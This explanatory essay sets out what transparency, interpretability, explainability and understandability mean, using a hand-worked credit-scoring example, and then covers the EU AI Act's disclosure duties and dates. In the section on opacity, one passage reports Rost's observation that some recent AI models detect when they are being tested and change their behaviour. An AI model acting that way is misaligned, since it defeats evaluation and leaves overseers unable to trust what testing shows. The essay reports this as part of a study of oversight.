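# Explainability, transparency and understandability of algorithms: what the terms mean and how regulation pursues them

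## How algorithmic decisions come to be opaque

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Lenders, employers, courts and public agencies use programs to make such decisions or to advise the people who make them. Often the person affected cannot find out how the program reached its result, and sometimes nobody can. Researchers call this opacity. Proposals for overcoming it are called transparency, interpretability, explainability and understandability. People often use these terms interchangeably, and legislators have written several of them into law. Opacity has more than one cause, and a measure that removes one can leave the others in place.

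### From facts about a person to a decision

An algorithm is a fixed series of steps that leads from an input to a result, such as the school method for long division. When a lender assesses an applicant, the input is a set of facts about the applicant, such as income or missed payments, called features. The rule that turns the features into a result is the model. In lending, the result is usually a score, a number that ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay, and the lender approves those whose score reaches a chosen threshold.

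Lenders want a score because applicants know far more about their own finances than a bank does. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who applies for credit in a foreign country without citizenship, formal employment or professional contacts there. With so little information, the bank may overcharge or refuse a sound borrower, or lend to someone who cannot repay.

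Here is a scoring model small enough to work by hand:

> Score = 2 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 3 × missed payments + 1 × years at the current address
>
> Approve at 6 or more.

An applicant who earns €3,000 a month, has missed one payment and has lived at the same address for one year scores 6 − 3 + 1 = 4, and the lender refuses the loan. An applicant who earns €2,000 a month, but has never missed a payment and has lived at the same address for four years, scores 4 − 0 + 4 = 8 and gets the loan.

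The numbers 2, −3 and 1 are the model's parameters, or weights. Because the rule only adds up separate contributions, each weight has the same effect for every applicant. One missed payment subtracts 3 points, as many as €1,500 of monthly income adds. Anyone with the formula can check the lender's arithmetic and see how many points each factor added or subtracted.

A credit expert could have picked those weights by judgement, but more often they come from training. The lender gathers records of past borrowers, including whether each one repaid, and runs a second algorithm that adjusts the weights until the scores separate those who repaid from those who did not, as accurately as that kind of formula allows. Even the simplest model trained this way is partly opaque. Anyone can see that a missed payment lowers the score by 3 points, but learning why it is 3 and not 2 would require the old loan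 records and the details of the training. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025), a paper on AI governance, uses a similar distinction from the philosopher Boge, between the opacity of a model's training and the opacity of what the trained model contains.

The threshold is a business decision based on how many bad loans the lender is willing to accept. Real systems also tend to add other rules to the model. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) mentions blacklists, whitelists and other business rules, as well as systems that combine the predictions of several models. So a lender could publish its full scoring formula and still reject the applicant for something that is not in it.

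Suppose the lender records 100 features instead of three, and the effect of one can depend on another. A missed payment might count for less after ten years at one address. A rule with one weight for each feature and one for each of the 4,950 pairs has 5,050 weights. The effect of a missed payment is then its own weight plus 99 adjustments, each multiplied by another fact about the applicant, so one missed payment can change two applicants' scores by quite different amounts.

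That model is still small by current standards. A neural network passes the features through layers of intermediate quantities that nobody chose or named. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, describes trained models whose internal state can include millions of interdependent features. Lenders have a reason to accept this complexity, because Bauer and colleagues argue that the processes behind repayment are unlikely to be simple, so a short formula will often group together borrowers with very different risks.

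### Secrecy, illiteracy and scale

Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), traced opacity to three sources: deliberate secrecy by companies and states, most people's lack of technical literacy, and the scale and form of learned models. The three-feature scorer can be opaque because it is kept secret or because people lack the technical literacy to understand it, but only something like the larger model can be opaque because of its scale.

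Some algorithmic decisions are opaque because the method is kept secret. A lender may treat its formula as a trade secret, even if it is one line of arithmetic, and send a refused applicant a letter with no figures in it. The lender can remove this opacity by publishing the formula or, if it fears copying, showing it in confidence to a court or an auditor. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) places COMPAS in this class. Some American judges consult this commercial program, which estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again, when sentencing. In a case about COMPAS, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method because the vendor keeps it secret. The court allowed judges to go on using the scores, but required written warnings and forbade judges to let a score determine the sentence. Rost holds that any reviewer with statistical training could assess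 the tool if given access, and that compulsory disclosure would resolve most of the difficulty in justifying its use to defendants. This is an inference from the type of model COMPAS is, since the formula itself remains secret.

Suppose the lender publishes its rule as program code. An applicant who cannot read code still cannot understand the rule, even though it is no longer secret and a programmer could make it out in a minute. Publishing more code will not help. Burrell suggested education as a remedy. A quicker one is for the lender to explain in plain language that the missed payment took off 3 points and that the applicant fell 2 points short. Another option, so far only a proposal from Bauer and colleagues, is a trusted intermediary between scoring companies and consumers that would produce reports on how the scores work.

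Scale can make a model opaque even to experts. A statistician who has the code and all 5,050 weights can reproduce an applicant's score exactly, yet be unable to explain in a form anyone could use why it was low. Burrell's example was a neural network that reads handwritten digits. A person might look for a loop or an upright stroke, but the network does not divide the task into parts that a person would recognise. The remedies are technical. Engineers can build a model simple enough to follow, or they can keep the complex one and compute a simplified account of it afterwards, which may be wrong.

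None of these remedies can substitute for another. Publishing the 5,050 weights ends the secrecy but doesn't help the applicant understand the decision. Replacing the large model with the three-feature one doesn't help either if the lender keeps the new model secret. The term "black box" obscures the difference between secrecy and complexity because, as Mittelstadt notes, people use it both for models whose workings they cannot access and for models whose workings are accessible but too complex to understand. A company can exploit this confusion by blaming complexity when the real obstacle is that it doesn't want to disclose the model.

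Later writers have classified opacity differently. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* groups secrecy with inadequate documentation and poor interface design as "accidental" opacity, which organisations can and should reduce. It distinguishes this from the opacity intrinsic to complex models, which it argues should be managed ethically instead. The boundary between the two is not entirely firm. A deep neural network may be inherently hard to follow, but a lender does not have to use one, so the opacity of its lending decisions is partly the lender's choice.

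*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity. "Shallow" opacity comes from power structures and "standard" opacity from the method of processing, which correspond roughly to Burrell's secrecy and scale. "Deep" opacity lies in the data. For example, nobody can know today everything that a file of addresses and payment records will reveal once someone applies a new method to it or combines it with another file. Explaining the current model does not remove that uncertainty. The chapter concludes that avoiding deep opacity would take massive changes in data science, including doing without identifiable data.

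Rost adds a problem specific to the most capable AI systems. Some recent models detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, which a credit scorer cannot do. Rost argues that even full access to the weights and training logs does not solve this. Rost also hypothesises that disclosure generally becomes less effective as systems surpass their overseers, based on six cases that one person rated.

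### Who asks for an account, and why

Whether a model is opaque also depends on who is trying to understand it. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the roles people can have in relation to a system, from creating it to auditing it, and applies them to a loan application. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) instead puts the people who operate a system and the people subject to its decisions into one community of "users", even though a loan officer and a rejected applicant want different things.

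Developers want explanations so that they can find faults in a model. Bauer and colleagues describe a well-known image-recognition model that relied on snow in the background to tell wolves from dogs. A credit model can also rely on something irrelevant, and high accuracy may hide the fault. Developers were also the main early users of explanation tools. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) found that most of the deployments it studied served engineers debugging a model rather than the people the model affected. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) still described this as a problem, because researchers had often built the methods for inspecting models and nobody could be sure that they suited anyone else.

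Tomsett and colleagues distinguish the lender's employee who enters the applicant's details and passes on the result from the senior staff who decided how the lender should act on a given score. The employee has to answer the customer. Senior staff need to know when to trust the model and when to overrule it, and they are legally required to justify refusals.

They may not be able to do either. Many firms buy their systems from outside, and the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, shows how little some of them know about what they have bought. Outside vendors supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems deeply, and 81% relied mainly on the vendor's assurances about safety, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*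 (2026). The figures are at best a rough guide to credit scoring, because they cover all kinds of AI and are based on self-reported answers from about 100 firms. Still, an operator that knows so little about its system is not much better placed than the applicant.

Auditors and regulators care less about one refusal than about the pattern across thousands of decisions. The example scorer awards a point for every year at an address, so a supervisor can see from the formula that it puts recent immigrants at a disadvantage. Finding out how many newcomers the rule shuts out, and whether they would have repaid, requires data on the whole pool of applicants. Supervisors also want formal documentation that they can check against legal standards. Martens and colleagues point out that this can conflict with the simplicity that the people affected want, while the fine detail that helps a developer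 may overwhelm those people.

The public has a stake in these decisions even when no individual has a complaint. Rost draws on political theory to argue that people bound by a decision must be able to assess the reasons for it, and that whoever decides must answer to a body with the power to impose consequences. Some members of the public are past borrowers whose records were used to train the lender's model, often without their knowledge. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that they may have moral objections to the use of their data in judging others. Asking the lender to delete the data may not change the model, since a neural network keeps its weights until somebody retrains it.

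The applicant wants to know why credit was denied and whether anything can be done about it. Martens and colleagues separate two easily confused questions: why the system denied credit, and why the applicant is not creditworthy. For the example scorer, the first question has an exact answer. The income added 6 points, the missed payment subtracted 3, the year at the address added 1, and the total was too low. The formula cannot show whether this applicant would have defaulted. Years at an address may go along with reliable repayment without causing it, so a model that uses them can predict well on average and still be wrong about this applicant.

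Bauer and colleagues observe that an applicant may also suspect discrimination and want to know whether a lawsuit is worth pursuing. People's own questions range even more widely. In the study *Information That Matters* (2024), people with little knowledge of AI could ask anything about systems that might one day judge them, and researchers answered aloud. Among other things, the study highlights the intention behind a system, which can't be found by examining its weights.

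## What the four terms mean and how they differ

Transparency means that information about a system, its use and its makers is available to some audience. A lender may be transparent about its scoring formula, or only about its refusal rates. A model is interpretable if a person can follow its workings directly. The three-feature credit scorer is interpretable because anyone who can multiply and add can get from the applicant's facts to the refusal. Explainability is the ability of a system, or of the people who run it, to give an account of how it works or of a single output. Understandability is how well a given person grasps and can use what others have disclosed or explained. An accountant may understand a refusal letter that is of no use to the applicant.

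Many writers use the terms differently. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) reported that the people who write AI standards did not agree on what explainability or interpretability means. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability ill-defined, and *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) also says that explainability has no settled definition that engineers can work with.

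"Transparency" is confusing partly because it can describe either a system or what a person knows about it, as Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) illustrates the difference with an object falling off a table. Nothing about the fall is hidden, but how well observers understand it depends on how much physics they know.

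### Where the definitions clash

The sharpest conflict is over transparency. Mittelstadt reserves the word for how people designed and tested a model and who governs it, and uses interpretability for how the model works. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) instead uses transparency for how the model works. Suppose the lender publishes its test results and the name of the manager responsible, but not the formula. This makes the lender more transparent in Mittelstadt's sense but changes nothing in Lipton's, because the scorer was already simple enough for a person to take in at once, whether or not outsiders can see it.

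Policy documents use "transparency" even more loosely. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, cite a count of the principles in 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, in which transparency was the most common. They trace its appeal to the metaphor that knowing is seeing, which makes transparency sound good even when no one has said what should be visible, or to whom. They also describe a report on "algorithmic transparency" that lists seven things to address, only one of which is specifically about algorithms.

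Interpretability has no settled definition either. Lipton uses the term broadly, to include explanations computed after the fact. Nannini and colleagues define it as a human cognitive ability, and so as a property of the person rather than the model. Other researchers treat it as a synonym for explainability. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) reject that view, with good reason, in *Get Your Act Together*. A reasonably skilled user can follow a simple linear model without an explanation, but its weights will probably mean nothing to a layperson. Such a model is interpretable, but a layperson still needs a person or program to explain it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) draws a similar distinction, calling interpretability a passive characteristic of a model and explainability an active one.

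### Transparent models and explanations added afterwards

To clear up the confusion, Lipton insisted that anyone making a claim about interpretability first define the term, and he supplied several definitions. Three concern how a model works.

A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from its inputs and weights in a reasonable time. The three-feature scorer needs three multiplications, an addition, a subtraction and a comparison with the threshold. The larger model from the previous section, with 100 features and a weight for every pair, needs about 10,000 multiplications and 5,000 additions. At ten seconds per step, one applicant would take about 42 hours. Both models are linear, in that they only add up weighted terms, yet the larger one takes far longer to work through. Lipton therefore denies that linear models are interpretable by nature, since a big enough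 one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

This test is ambiguous when applied to decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree twenty questions deep can have more than a million end points, yet twenty answers are enough to classify any one case. A person can therefore easily follow one applicant through the tree but cannot hold the whole tree in mind. Lipton suggests that simulatability may therefore come in two types. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that tracing one path cannot make a whole model transparent, since that path might immediately produce an error message.

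Decomposability means that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own, as in the scorer. If the lender replaced missed payments with a bought-in figure called "consumer index 7", the arithmetic would be just as easy, but nobody could say what a third of it meant. So a model can be simulatable without being decomposable, at least on Lipton's wording. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by contrast, counts every simulatable model as decomposable. Even familiar features can mislead. Lipton notes that a model may link flu vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its other features include old age, infancy or weak immunity.

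The third property, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, but Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* cites Lipton's framework but uses the same phrase for a model whose calculation from input to output can be examined. An author who calls a credit model algorithmically transparent could therefore mean either how the lender found the weights or how the weights produce a score.

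Lipton contrasts all of these with post-hoc explanation, which is an account of an output computed after the fact, usually by probing the model from outside. It might be a sentence, a picture or a list of similar cases. People explain their own decisions this way. A loan officer can give reasons for a refusal but cannot show the brain processes that led to it, and the reasons and the processes may not match. Post-hoc explanation lets a lender keep an opaque model and whatever accuracy it brings. Lipton worries that developers will end up optimising for explanations that sound plausible, much as admissions officers have used words like "leadership" to cover racial or gender discrimination. The distinction isn't absolute, since some post-hoc methods try to work out what a model's weights are doing.

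### Rudin's line between interpreting and explaining

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) draws a much sharper boundary. It describes an interpretable model as one whose designers have restricted its form so that it is useful to someone or respects known facts about its subject. For example, a lender might forbid the score to rise when missed payments rise. Rudin does not offer one definition for all purposes, because helpful restrictions vary from field to field. In Rudin's account, such a model provides its own explanation, which matches what the model computes.

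For Rudin, an "explanation" in the usual technical sense is a second model that imitates the original. She argues that the copy must be wrong somewhere, because the lender could use a perfect copy in place of the original. A copy that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Even if the two models agree closely, they may use different features. Rudin would call these copies "summaries of predictions" and use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead.

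The argument is strong against imitations and weaker against plain statements about a decision. In the running example, "Without the missed payment you would have scored 7 and got the loan" is true of the refused applicant, even though it leaves out most of the formula. Mittelstadt allows for this by treating the second model as a tool from which people can derive explanatory statements, rather than as the explanation itself. Those statements may still be false. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model does.

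### What an expert with full access may still not know

The philosopher Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program that even a skilled insider with full access to it may lack. Functional transparency is knowing which rule the program follows. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that rule, which takes more than being able to read the code. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data.

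Each kind of transparency can be present without the others. An engineer can trace every unit of a small neural network and still not know what rule it has learned, in which case the network lacks functional transparency. Programmers of climate models add local fixes, called kludges, that make the program work but have no principled justification. After enough of them, the program may no longer follow the algorithm on paper. Cosmologists found errors in two standard software packages only by running the same model in both and comparing the results.

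Run transparency is the kind a refused applicant might need most. Suppose the applicant has lived at the same address for four years, but a clerk typed 1. The true score is 7, enough for approval, but the recorded score is 4. The formula and code are correct, so only a record of that run, with its inputs, would reveal the mistake. Rudin shows how common such mistakes could be with the COMPAS risk score, which takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistyped 1% of them, more than half of all forms would contain an error (about 73%, if the errors are independent).

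### Explainable to whom, and about what

The definitions so far include little about the person who receives an explanation. In *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) focus on that person. They coded 229 papers, then discussed the competing definitions with six philosophers and psychologists. They define a system as explainable to an addressee, with respect to some aspect and in a given context, if and only if there is an explainer whose information enables the addressee to understand that aspect in that context.

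A claim that a system is explainable is incomplete unless it specifies which aspect of the system can be explained, to whom and in what context. The aspect might be one decision, the system's accuracy, its internal parameters or the purpose behind it, and a system may be explainable in one of these respects but not in another. The addressee might be a developer who wants the code or an applicant who wants a one-sentence explanation. Context includes time pressure and stakes, so an account that serves a judge over several weeks may not suit a customer at a counter.

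Because the definition is based on understanding, researchers can test for explainability with questionnaires or usability studies. A questionnaire that asks applicants whether the letter was clear measures only their impression. A stricter one would describe a few new applicants and ask the reader to predict who gets the loan, which is closer to the school examinations that *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* uses as a comparison. The definition also leaves a gap for regulation, because it requires only that an explainer exist who could bring about understanding. A lender could therefore run an explainable system and never explain anything to anyone.

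Gyevnar and colleagues use a much weaker definition, under which a system is explainable if it automatically generates a second output that has the form of an explanation for the first. They add that the system should communicate its reasoning relevantly, but they mention accuracy only in a separate list of what an explainable AI system should achieve. Judged by form alone, a program that attaches a well-formed sentence to every refusal is explainable, whatever the sentence says. Chazette and colleagues would first check whether the sentence helped anyone understand the refusal better. This is worth checking because, in their literature review, they recorded harm to understandability as well as gains, and noted that explanations can overwhelm users with too much information.

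### The words in official documents

Official definitions have not ended the disagreement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a guide to managing the risks of AI, the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists "accountable and transparent" as one characteristic of trustworthy AI and "explainable and interpretable" as another. NIST therefore groups transparency with accountability, roughly as Mittelstadt would, but it also groups explainability with interpretability, which Rudin wants to keep apart.

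In the online notes *Transparency vs. Explainability vs. Interpretability*, transparency is about what happened, explainability is about how the system made a decision, and interpretability is about why it made the decision and what that means. For the refused applicant, the "what" is a score of 4 and a refusal. The "how" is the points for income, missed payments and address. The "why" is that a 4 signals more risk than the lender will accept. The scheme is workable, but it uses "interpretability" for what an output means to its user, whereas Lipton and Rudin would use the word for the "how".

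NIST is revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those removals don't directly affect these terms, though a new version could still reword them.

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the European Commission, used transparency as an umbrella term for explainability, communication and traceability in its 2019 guidelines. Traceability means keeping records that let someone reconstruct a decision later. Explainability is therefore part of transparency in the European guidelines, but a separate, related concept in the American framework. The group also used the term "explicability", which, according to Nannini and colleagues, covers a system's capabilities and purpose as well as its decisions.

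The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act set a more practical standard. It required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. "Users" meant the organisations operating the system, which the final Act calls deployers. By the definitions above, this standard is closer to understandability than to transparency, but the system has to be understandable only to the bank, so a scoring system could meet the standard without the applicant learning anything.

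British guidance uses "explanation" to include some of what Mittelstadt calls transparency. Mittelstadt describes a report by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute that distinguishes six kinds of explanation. One gives the rationale for a decision. The others cover who is responsible for the system, what data it used, and what its makers did about fairness, safety and social impact. Under the report's definition, the lender gives the applicant an explanation by saying which manager is responsible for the scorer, which Mittelstadt would class as transparency.

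### Four test cases

Four variations on the credit example show that an algorithm can have some of these properties without the others. In each one, the refused applicant is the person who needs to understand.

| Case | Transparent? | Interpretable? | Explainable? | Understandable to the applicant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published code for the 5,050-weight model | Yes | No | Only if someone builds an account of it | No |
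| Three-feature rule, kept secret | No | Yes | Yes, but the lender stays silent | No |
| Neural network with an explanation attached | Partly | No | In form; in substance only if the explanation is faithful | The explanation perhaps, the network no |
| Clear but false explanation of the three-feature rule | No | Yes | Yes, but the lender has not done it | The letter yes, the decision no |

Publishing the large model does not help the applicant directly, but it lets a journalist or researcher run the code on invented applicants who differ only in years at their address and see how the score changes. The published model is still not transparent in Lipton's sense, because nobody can follow it. People can therefore misunderstand each other when one uses "transparent" to mean that a model is published and another uses it to mean that a person can follow the model.

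The applicant could easily follow the secret rule but never sees it, so a law requiring lenders to use only interpretable models would not help.

With the neural network, the applicant has to rely on the attached explanation, and a fluent explanation can distract from what the lender has not disclosed. The lender may release the explanation but withhold the network, its training data and its error rates, leaving the applicant unable to check whether the explanation is accurate.

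A false explanation can arise without any intention to deceive. Suppose people who rent move more often than people who own, so that most of the applicants the lender refuses are renters. An analyst who sees only the decisions might fit a simple rule, "renters are refused", and find that it predicts them quite well. But the scorer has no feature for renting. A renter who bought their flat and stayed in it would have the same score the next day. A letter giving renting as the reason for refusal would be clear, but it would leave the applicant with a worse understanding of the decision than before.

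Rudin gives a real example of the same error. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses only age and criminal history could produce the same pattern. Rudin concludes that COMPAS might depend on race only through those correlations. Even so, that would not make its results fair, and outsiders cannot determine which factors it uses because its formula is still secret.

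### Does explanation crowd out transparency?

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, argue that policymakers have let explanation replace transparency, and that this leaves the public worse off. They distinguish disclosure, in which outsiders see the documents, data or code, from communication, in which whoever holds the information tells outsiders about it. For example, a lender that publishes its formula is disclosing, while one that writes "your payment history counted against you" is communicating and chooses what to mention.

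Their objection starts from that control, because the company that supplies the explanation usually supplies the model too and has a stake in how the model looks. Different methods applied to one decision can single out different features, so the company can choose the explanation that suits it. Researchers have also shown that a model's owner can manipulate explanations to hide bias from auditors. Once people mistake an explanation for transparency, opening the model seems unnecessary and keeping it secret begins to seem reasonable.

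Busuioc and colleagues cite the European Central Bank as a precedent. Under pressure to open its records, the bank answered that transparency also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it. As an example of the harm, Busuioc and colleagues describe a Dutch tax authority's algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background in checks on childcare benefits. When people challenged the system, officials told them they could not access the algorithm's inputs. It seems unlikely that an explanation from those officials would have exposed the problem.

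Some critics of disclosure answer that it is often unnecessary and sometimes harmful. Kroll and colleagues, whom Busuioc and colleagues quote, say that publishing source code may help tax cheats and still leave readers knowing too little. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford make the more fundamental objection that being able to see a system is not the same as knowing how it works or being able to govern it. Applied to a large neural network, this objection threatens the whole distinction between disclosure and communication. Nobody can understand millions of weights just by looking at them. Whoever receives them must use tools to make sense of them, and those tools produce explanations, with all the usual faults. Disclosure would then change who does the explaining without giving anyone a direct view of the system.

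Busuioc and colleagues accept that most citizens will not understand a model by looking at it. They rely on journalists, academics and campaign groups to act as "fire alarms" on citizens' behalf, and they describe disclosure as necessary but not sufficient. It also matters who does the explaining, because an outside researcher has no product to protect and a second researcher can check the first one's work. If nobody independent can compare an explanation with the model, the public has to trust an interested party.

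That is a good argument for giving access to somebody competent, but it does not by itself show that the public must have access, because a confidential auditor could make the comparison too. Busuioc and colleagues would answer that confidentiality stops the auditor from speaking out. Under the draft AI Act, supervisory authorities could obtain source code in some circumstances, but secrecy rules limited what they could pass on to parliaments, the press or campaign groups. Busuioc and colleagues also complained that the draft gave individuals no right to information about the systems used on them. The final Act added a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but the organisation that made the decision supplies the explanation, so in their terms it is still communication.

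## Transparency through disclosure

While an explanation usually concerns one decision, disclosure covers the system as a whole, including its purpose, its training data, its error rate and who is responsible for it. Few refused applicants will read such material, and most disclosure rules don't depend on their doing so. The rules send each document to someone who is supposed to be able to act on it, such as the bank that buys the system or the authority that supervises the bank. Nannini, in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (2024), cites the legal scholar Kaminski's view that EU data protection law already works in layers, with general information for individuals and deeper access for regulators and outside experts. Each layer is useful only if someone fills in the documents honestly and someone competent reads them.

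### Datasheets and model cards

Researchers proposed the best-known disclosure formats before any law required them. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru and colleagues borrowed an idea from electronics, where even a cheap component comes with a sheet listing its operating limits. Their datasheet covers a dataset's purpose, contents, collection and cleaning, and the uses to avoid. Mitchell and colleagues then proposed the model card, a short document on a model's intended uses, test results and known limitations. Both formats are mainly for buyers and other developers.

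A datasheet for the example credit scorer would show that its training records cover only people who got loans, with nothing on how refused applicants would have behaved. The model card would break the errors down by group. Suppose one applicant in ten is new to their address, and the scorer is wrong about 40% of these newcomers but only 5% of everyone else. Its overall error rate would be 8.5%, which looks respectable but hides the high error rate among newcomers. But these formats are voluntary, so a lender can leave out a breakdown it doesn't like.

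### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act requires much of this documentation for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the example of credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. The Act is aimed at systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so it probably would not cover a scoring formula that a credit expert wrote by hand, but it may cover the same formula if its weights were learned from loan records.

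Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force six days earlier. It amended the Act to postpone these duties because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. The dates below are for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit and hiring, and for the duties that apply more widely.

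| Duty | Main readers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Authorities and certification bodies | 2 December 2027 |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Organisations that use the system | 2 December 2027 |
| Entry in the EU database (Article 49) | The public | 2 August 2026, at least on paper |
| Notices about chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition (Article 50) | People exposed to them | 2 August 2026 |
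| Machine-readable marks on generated content (Article 50(2)) | Detection software | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Documentation of general-purpose models (Article 53) | Authorities, other developers and the public | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |

High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

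The treatment of older systems matters more than the postponement. A high-risk system already in use before its start date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The law firm Cooley notes that this grace period covers a whole type and model, so once one unit is lawfully on the market, the provider can keep selling identical ones. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but private banks have no such deadline. A bank that puts a credit-scoring system into service in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could avoid these duties indefinitely. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether supervisors treat retraining on new loan records as a significant change.

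### The technical file and the instructions

Under Article 11, a provider must complete a technical file before selling the system and keep it up to date. The contents listed in Annex IV include the system's general logic, the main design choices, what the system optimises for and how much its different parameters matter. The provider must also describe where the training data came from and how it was selected, labelled and cleaned, and include signed test reports and accuracy figures for the groups on whom the system will be used.

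For the example scorer, such a file would help explain why a missed payment lowers the score by 3 points rather than 2. It might not contain the approval threshold of 6, because the provider may sell the score and let each bank set its own threshold.

The file is meant for national authorities and for notified bodies, which certify products before sale. But among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve a notified body, according to the European Parliament and Council. The maker of a credit scorer assesses its own compliance, and nobody outside the company has to read the file before the scorer goes on sale. Smaller firms may use a simplified form. Larger ones may struggle to find a suitable format. In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues found that existing templates did not both meet the Act's requirements and cover a system's whole life, and they published their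 own.

Article 13 keeps the standard from the Commission's draft that deployers, the organisations that use the system, must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, foreseeable risks and measures for human oversight. This would help firms that buy a system and know little about how it works. But some of the most useful items are qualified. Providers must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", and its performance on particular groups only "when appropriate". The provider of a neural network that offers no explanations might argue that it has nothing to describe, although the general duty to make the output interpretable would weaken that argument.

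The instructions must also describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect and read the system's logs, which are automatic records of its operation. These logs could provide what Creel calls run transparency. A mistake like the clerk's mistyped years at an address would show up in a log that includes the inputs, but not in one that records only the time and the score. The Act specifies minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, but not for credit scoring.

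### A register the public can search

Some cities already publish registers of the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020. Article 71 of the AI Act requires the Commission to set up a database for the whole EU, most of it open to the public. Under Annex VIII, the information a provider of a high-risk system must enter includes the system's purpose, the countries where it is available and a "basic and concise description" of its inputs and operating logic.

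For the example scorer, one sentence naming the three features would probably satisfy that last requirement. However, the provider must also upload the instructions for use, except in law enforcement and migration. A journalist could therefore use the register to read the accuracy figures that the provider wrote for banks, as well as the short description.

The register is less useful to a refused applicant. Under Article 49, providers must register their products, but among the organisations that use them, only public bodies must also register. An applicant could look up a commercial scoring product and still not know whether a particular private bank uses it, though a bank that built its own scoring system would appear as the provider.

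The start date for registration is also unclear. The amending law postponed only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and registration comes in a later section. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, therefore lists the duty as formally applicable since 2 August 2026. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* relays a report that the database step appears to have been delayed to the second half of 2027. The postponed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so it is hard to see how an authority could fault a provider for not registering one before those rules apply.

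### Notices and labels

Article 50 of the Act requires providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on generated or manipulated content. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, deployers must disclose deepfakes, the use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, and AI-written text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it. People must get this information no later than their first interaction or exposure.

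These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Only the marking duty had a grace period, which ended on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the marking and labelling rules. The fine for not marking content can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

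A notice of this kind discloses that AI is present but not how it works, and it may not cover the most important decision. A bank's chatbot, for example, must already identify itself as AI, but the AI Act's requirement that deployers tell people when a high-risk system helps to decide about them has been postponed to December 2027. Until then, an applicant who wants to know about the bank's scoring system has to rely on other law, chiefly data protection. Article 86 separately covers explanations of individual decisions.

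### General-purpose and frontier models

A bank may build its loan assistant on a language model that another company trained. Article 53 requires developers of such general-purpose models to disclose different information to different audiences. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, can request documentation of training, testing and evaluation. Companies building on the model receive enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, subject to protection for trade secrets. The public gets a summary of the training content. Open-source developers don't have to prepare the first two sets of documents unless their model poses systemic risks, but they must still publish the summary.

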